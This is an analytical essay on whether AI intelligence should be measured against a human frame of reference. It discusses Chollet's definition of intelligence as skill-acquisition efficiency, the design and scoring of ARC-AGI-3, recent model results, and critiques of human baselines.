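No proof checker can verify a research proposal, and it may take years to learn whether it was a good idea. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's attempt to test models on this sort of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

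Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tests favour well-defined tasks over messy real work, because they leave out work that a program can't mark. METR has some evidence for this. Agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. The Remote Labor Index covers messier projects but relies on human judges.

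OpenAI's figures for its own research staff also measure tasks by estimated human time, but they come closer to ordinary work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46 per cent of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. They were still weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looked finished could need a lot of correction.

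People also choose the questions, even when a computer or an event supplies the answers. Chandra and colleagues invited specialists they knew, and hard calculations with definite answers are easier to find in some fields, such as quantum field theory, than in others. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, its tournament questions draw on the website's own community. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems it gave its model.

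An AI system could choose its own questions, but Chandra and colleagues think that agents lack physicists' taste in problems. When asked for new problems, agents dwelt on details that a person might find uninteresting. When a problem was too hard, they seldom found a simpler one that was just as interesting, as a good researcher does. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions. When they disagreed with Astra about a number, they could redo the calculation and find their own mistake. They have no similar way to check whether a problem is interesting, so if an agent's taste were better than theirs, its problems might look dull to them until somebody solved one and found a use for the answer.

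## The case that a human frame of reference is necessary

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet writes that we would take no interest in a system whose abilities never overlapped with ours, and would not even perceive it as intelligent. He concludes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary", and says he disagrees with both universal intelligence and universal psychometrics.

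Chollet argues that no method is good at every problem, so intelligence exists only relative to a range of tasks, which he calls a scope. Human intelligence also has a limited scope, and for now it is the only intelligence that people can assess. He does not defend imitation as a measure, and he thinks the Turing test has distracted researchers because it relies on judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. He also accepts that minds very different from ours could exist and be valuable.

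### Why a measure needs a scope

Chollet begins with the No Free Lunch theorem, the result that all methods of searching for a good solution do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which may or may not hold a coin, and a searcher wants to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. The first box the searcher opens holds a coin in four of them, whichever box it is. In the other four, the second box opened holds a coin in two, and the last box holds one in one of the remaining two. The average number of boxes opened is therefore the same for every order, and for picking boxes at random. Careful thought can't help, because opening one box reveals nothing about the others.

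If whoever fills the boxes usually uses the one nearest the door, a searcher who starts there will do better. The theorem gives every problem equal weight, but Chollet points out that the tasks in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible problems. One method can therefore do better than another in the real world, though only because its assumptions suit the problems that occur there.

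The theorem does not show how specialised people are, because human intelligence might still suit every task in our universe. Chollet thinks much depends on whether it does. If human intelligence were universal, AI researchers would be looking for a single solution, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to find it. If it is a broad ability that works mainly on human problems, there is no single solution, and researchers have to say which tasks they want a machine to be good at.

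### How specialised people are

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. If researchers had many people run, swim, do sit-ups and throw basketballs, the results would be correlated, and factor analysis would produce a general factor of fitness much like *g*. Nobody would infer that a very fit person could handle any physical task. A human body can't survive in the atmosphere of Jupiter or, without equipment, in most of the ocean, but it can do far more than it evolved to do, such as climb Everest. Chollet thinks the mind is similar, adaptable well beyond its origins but unsuited to most conceivable tasks. Intelligence tests don't show this because their designers include only tasks that people can do.

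His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. With a modest number of points on a flat map, people find nearly the best route, in time roughly proportional to the number of points. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do much worse, even worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. The instructions differ by only one word, but people solve the first problem by eye, probably with abilities that evolved for navigation. People also pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

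These failures are good evidence that an unaided person is specialised, but weaker evidence about people with tools, since a person also wrote the rule that outperforms unaided people on long routes. Chollet replies that collaboration and tools make people more general, but never universal.

Writers draw opposite conclusions from the specialisation of the human mind. Chollet infers that AI researchers should say openly that they are aiming at a human range of tasks. Kelly and Ball start from much the same fact, that the human mind occupies a small part of a large space, and infer that it is a poor standard for other minds. Chollet disagrees with them about whether anyone can assess the rest of the space.

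### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on distinguishing skill from the ability to acquire it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer that they could have learned many other things. The inference fails for a machine whose developers supplied the skill, either by writing it into the program or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

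Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skill, over a scope of tasks. In a simplified notation, the formula is

*I* = average over tasks in the scope of [ *ωθ* × Σ *p* × *G* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving a task and *ω* is the value of reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each. The other three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest good solution:

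- *P*, for priors, is the fraction that the system contains before it starts.
- *E*, for experience, is the fraction that it receives in training. Information counts again if the system did not absorb it the first time.
- *G*, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that fits the training supplies.

Suppose the shortest good solution to a game is 100 bits long, and two systems both start with 20 bits of it. One needs 40 bits of experience to learn the game and the other needs 60. If *G* is 0.4 for both, and both always succeed, the quick learner scores 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the slow one scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A chess program that contains its whole solution from the start has a *G* of about zero, so it scores about zero however well it plays.

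Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, so his scores depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's do. The human frame of reference enters the formula only through the scope and the values *ω*. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would give high values to tasks relevant to people and zero to the rest. Someone interested in crows could use the same formula with a crow's tasks.

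### From puzzles to games

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, so Chollet designed a test based on the same idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. To keep prior knowledge equal, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. Many other animals share most of these assumptions, so the starting point is not exclusively human.

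Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that released a harder set of puzzles in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even on how to win. The games contain no words or numbers and no conventions such as green for "go".

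The foundation used people to decide which games to keep. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. Other checks involved no people. Except on the easy opening levels, a program pressing keys at random could not beat a level more than once in 10,000 tries. To check that two games were really different, the designers asked whether one program could play both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined.

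The score compares a system's moves with people's. Let *h* be the number of actions that the median person took among those who completed a level, and let *a* be the number that the AI took. The AI's score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

If people need 10 actions, the results are as follows.

| Actions by the AI | (*h*/*a*)² | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
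| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 400% | 115% |

The foundation squares the ratio so that a system can't get half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight, so under ARC Prize's published scoring rules, a system that finishes four of five levels can get at most 66.7 per cent for the game. No game can contribute more than 100 per cent.

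### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch, the leading models all scored below 1 per cent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.5 per cent. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Two months after the launch, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that newer models still scored only 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, but rapid improvement began in July.

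| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard set-up come from Zvi Mowshowitz's posts about the two models. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 99.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, evidently on adapted set-ups.

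In the standard set-up, a model keeps between moves only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up for OpenAI's models preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The dispute over which set-up is fairer started before Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3 per cent with these features in OpenAI's own run, compared with 7.8 per cent officially.

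The foundation uses a plain set-up because people can put their own intelligence into the software around a model. In an early trial, researchers wrote such software for Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one other game, but on another the score stayed at 0. Letting a model keep its own reasoning is different, because that change to the set-up contains nothing about the games. It also makes the comparison with people more equal, since the human players did not forget their thoughts after every move. The adapted scores are therefore better evidence of how these models compare with people, while the standard scores allow a like-for-like comparison between companies.

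Chollet's 2019 judgement of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, is now out of date. He wrote that systems trained this way could handle only situations close to those they had trained on, like a table that returns the nearest stored entry, though he allowed that later methods might do better. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with more computing power. Several models now score 98.5 per cent.

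Practice explains some of the progress on the puzzles. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar ones. Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colours in its reasoning about a puzzle that gave only numbers, though nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Practice is less likely to explain progress on the games, because the private games are deliberately different from those that developers can see. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

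The foundation does not regard this as proof of AGI, and said at launch that even a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do. The foundation's position is consistent with Chollet's definition, because the games sample only a small part of the human scope. His argument for that scope depends neither on his view of deep learning nor on whether machines have passed his tests.

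### What a perfect score leaves open

Whether a perfect score matches human performance depends on which humans set the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, about 42 per cent. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people finished each one.

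Earlier versions of the test also had a gap between what some people can solve and what the average person can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two testers, while Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* gives the average person's score as 66 per cent. The baseline for each level of ARC-AGI-3 comes only from people who completed it, so on the hard levels a machine is compared with the more successful players.

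In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between people's 100 per cent and AI's 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. That is too harsh, because the foundation states its selection rule openly. momom2 also objects that the score is close to a yes-or-no verdict on whether a system matches the best people. But the total does distinguish between systems below human level, as the scores of 7.8, 30.2 and 62.7 per cent show. The objection is partly right for single games, since the foundation has noticed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

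The objection is strongest above human level. A system that took half as many actions as people on every level would score 100 per cent on each game, the same as a system that took exactly as many. On average, Astra took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the baseline, but this hardly affects its score. The foundation had a good reason to introduce the limits, which prevent one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. If people need 20 actions and a program finds a trick that needs two, the ratio of human to program actions is 10 before squaring.

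Removing the limits would help only a little. A unit based on human performance can measure performance far above it, just as engineers rate engines at hundreds of horsepower, but every level of a game has a smallest possible number of actions. If people take 30 actions and the shortest solution takes 15, no system can use fewer than half as many actions as people. Harder games would leave more room for improvement, but the foundation keeps only games that some people can finish within about 20 minutes.

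The comparison also depends on which resource the testers count. Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. People were far cheaper even where Astra needed fewer moves. Chollet's definition gives a reason to count experience, and moves are a fair proxy for it, but a company choosing between Astra and people would look at the cost.

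Equal efficiency also does not mean that machines learn as people do. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 of their successful runs with 119 by models working inside specially built software. In half of the human runs, players described some rule loosely, for instance saying that an enemy follows the player's path without giving its exact delay. Models did so in only 14.3 per cent of their runs. One model recorded the exact rows that an enemy patrolled and the length of its round trip. Some of this difference may come from the software, since one of the three programs had models build a working simulation of the game, which requires exact rules. However, both people and models compared the games to ones they knew, and both sometimes recognised a rule before they had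 seen it operate.

Models with well-designed software now get nearly perfect scores on the public games, so Liu and colleagues propose games whose rules break familiar assumptions. Such games would remove some of the advantage that Core Knowledge gives people, so the human baseline would probably fall. A machine could then score higher without learning any faster.

### From a scope to the human scope

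The No Free Lunch theorem shows that a measure of intelligence can't treat all possible problems alike. Legg and Hutter's measure meets this requirement by giving more weight to simpler environments. Chollet is right that this is not an absolute scale, because the weighting and the reference machine behind it are both choices of scope. But the resulting scope is not a human one, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Chollet's scope to theirs.

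He prefers the human scope for a practical reason. He writes that "at this time" the space of tasks relevant to people is the only one we can meaningfully approach and assess. This claim is much weaker than saying that a human frame is necessary, and it could stop being true as methods improve.

The strength of the claim also depends on what "relevant to people" means. It might mean tasks that people can do, or tasks whose results people care about. A delivery company cares about the best route through 10,000 addresses, though no unaided person can find it. Testers can still rank two programs on this task by comparing the lengths of their routes, without knowing the best one. If relevance includes such tasks, the human scope extends far beyond human ability, and a test of it needs no human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 uses the narrower meaning, because it includes only games that people can finish.

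Chollet's argument is also about which tasks to include, not how to score them. ARC-AGI-3 uses people for both purposes. The foundation also estimates the fewest actions each game requires once a player understands it, and could score people and machines against that number instead. First-time players would be unlikely to reach 100 per cent, because exploring takes extra actions, but the scale would not depend on which ten people were tested.

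The best defence of a human frame is that a measure of intelligence has to matter to somebody. Psychologists accept an intelligence test partly because it predicts things people value, such as success at school, and nobody would use a test that predicted nothing they cared about. Chollet adds that people are bad at noticing intelligence unlike their own. We readily call animals intelligent when they use tools, but not an octopus when it matches its skin to the seabed, although its camouflage is complex and adaptable. Markets and natural selection also fit common definitions of intelligence, but few people call them intelligent.

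This record gives us reason to expect that people would overlook an alien intelligence, but it doesn't suggest that it would be less intelligent. It could even support the other side, since testers who know that people overlook unfamiliar abilities should look for them deliberately. Chollet's case of a system that shares no tasks with us is also extreme. Crows, chess engines and language models all share some tasks with people. The usual problem is that the overlap is only partial, so a test limited to the shared tasks gives the same score to a system that can do nothing else and to one that can do much more.

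People also care about tasks they do not perform themselves. A pest controller, for example, needs to know how well rats can find their way through a dark wall by smell and touch, which he could measure by timing them in a maze. The test would serve a human purpose, but its tasks would be based on what rats do, and timing himself in the maze would not help him.
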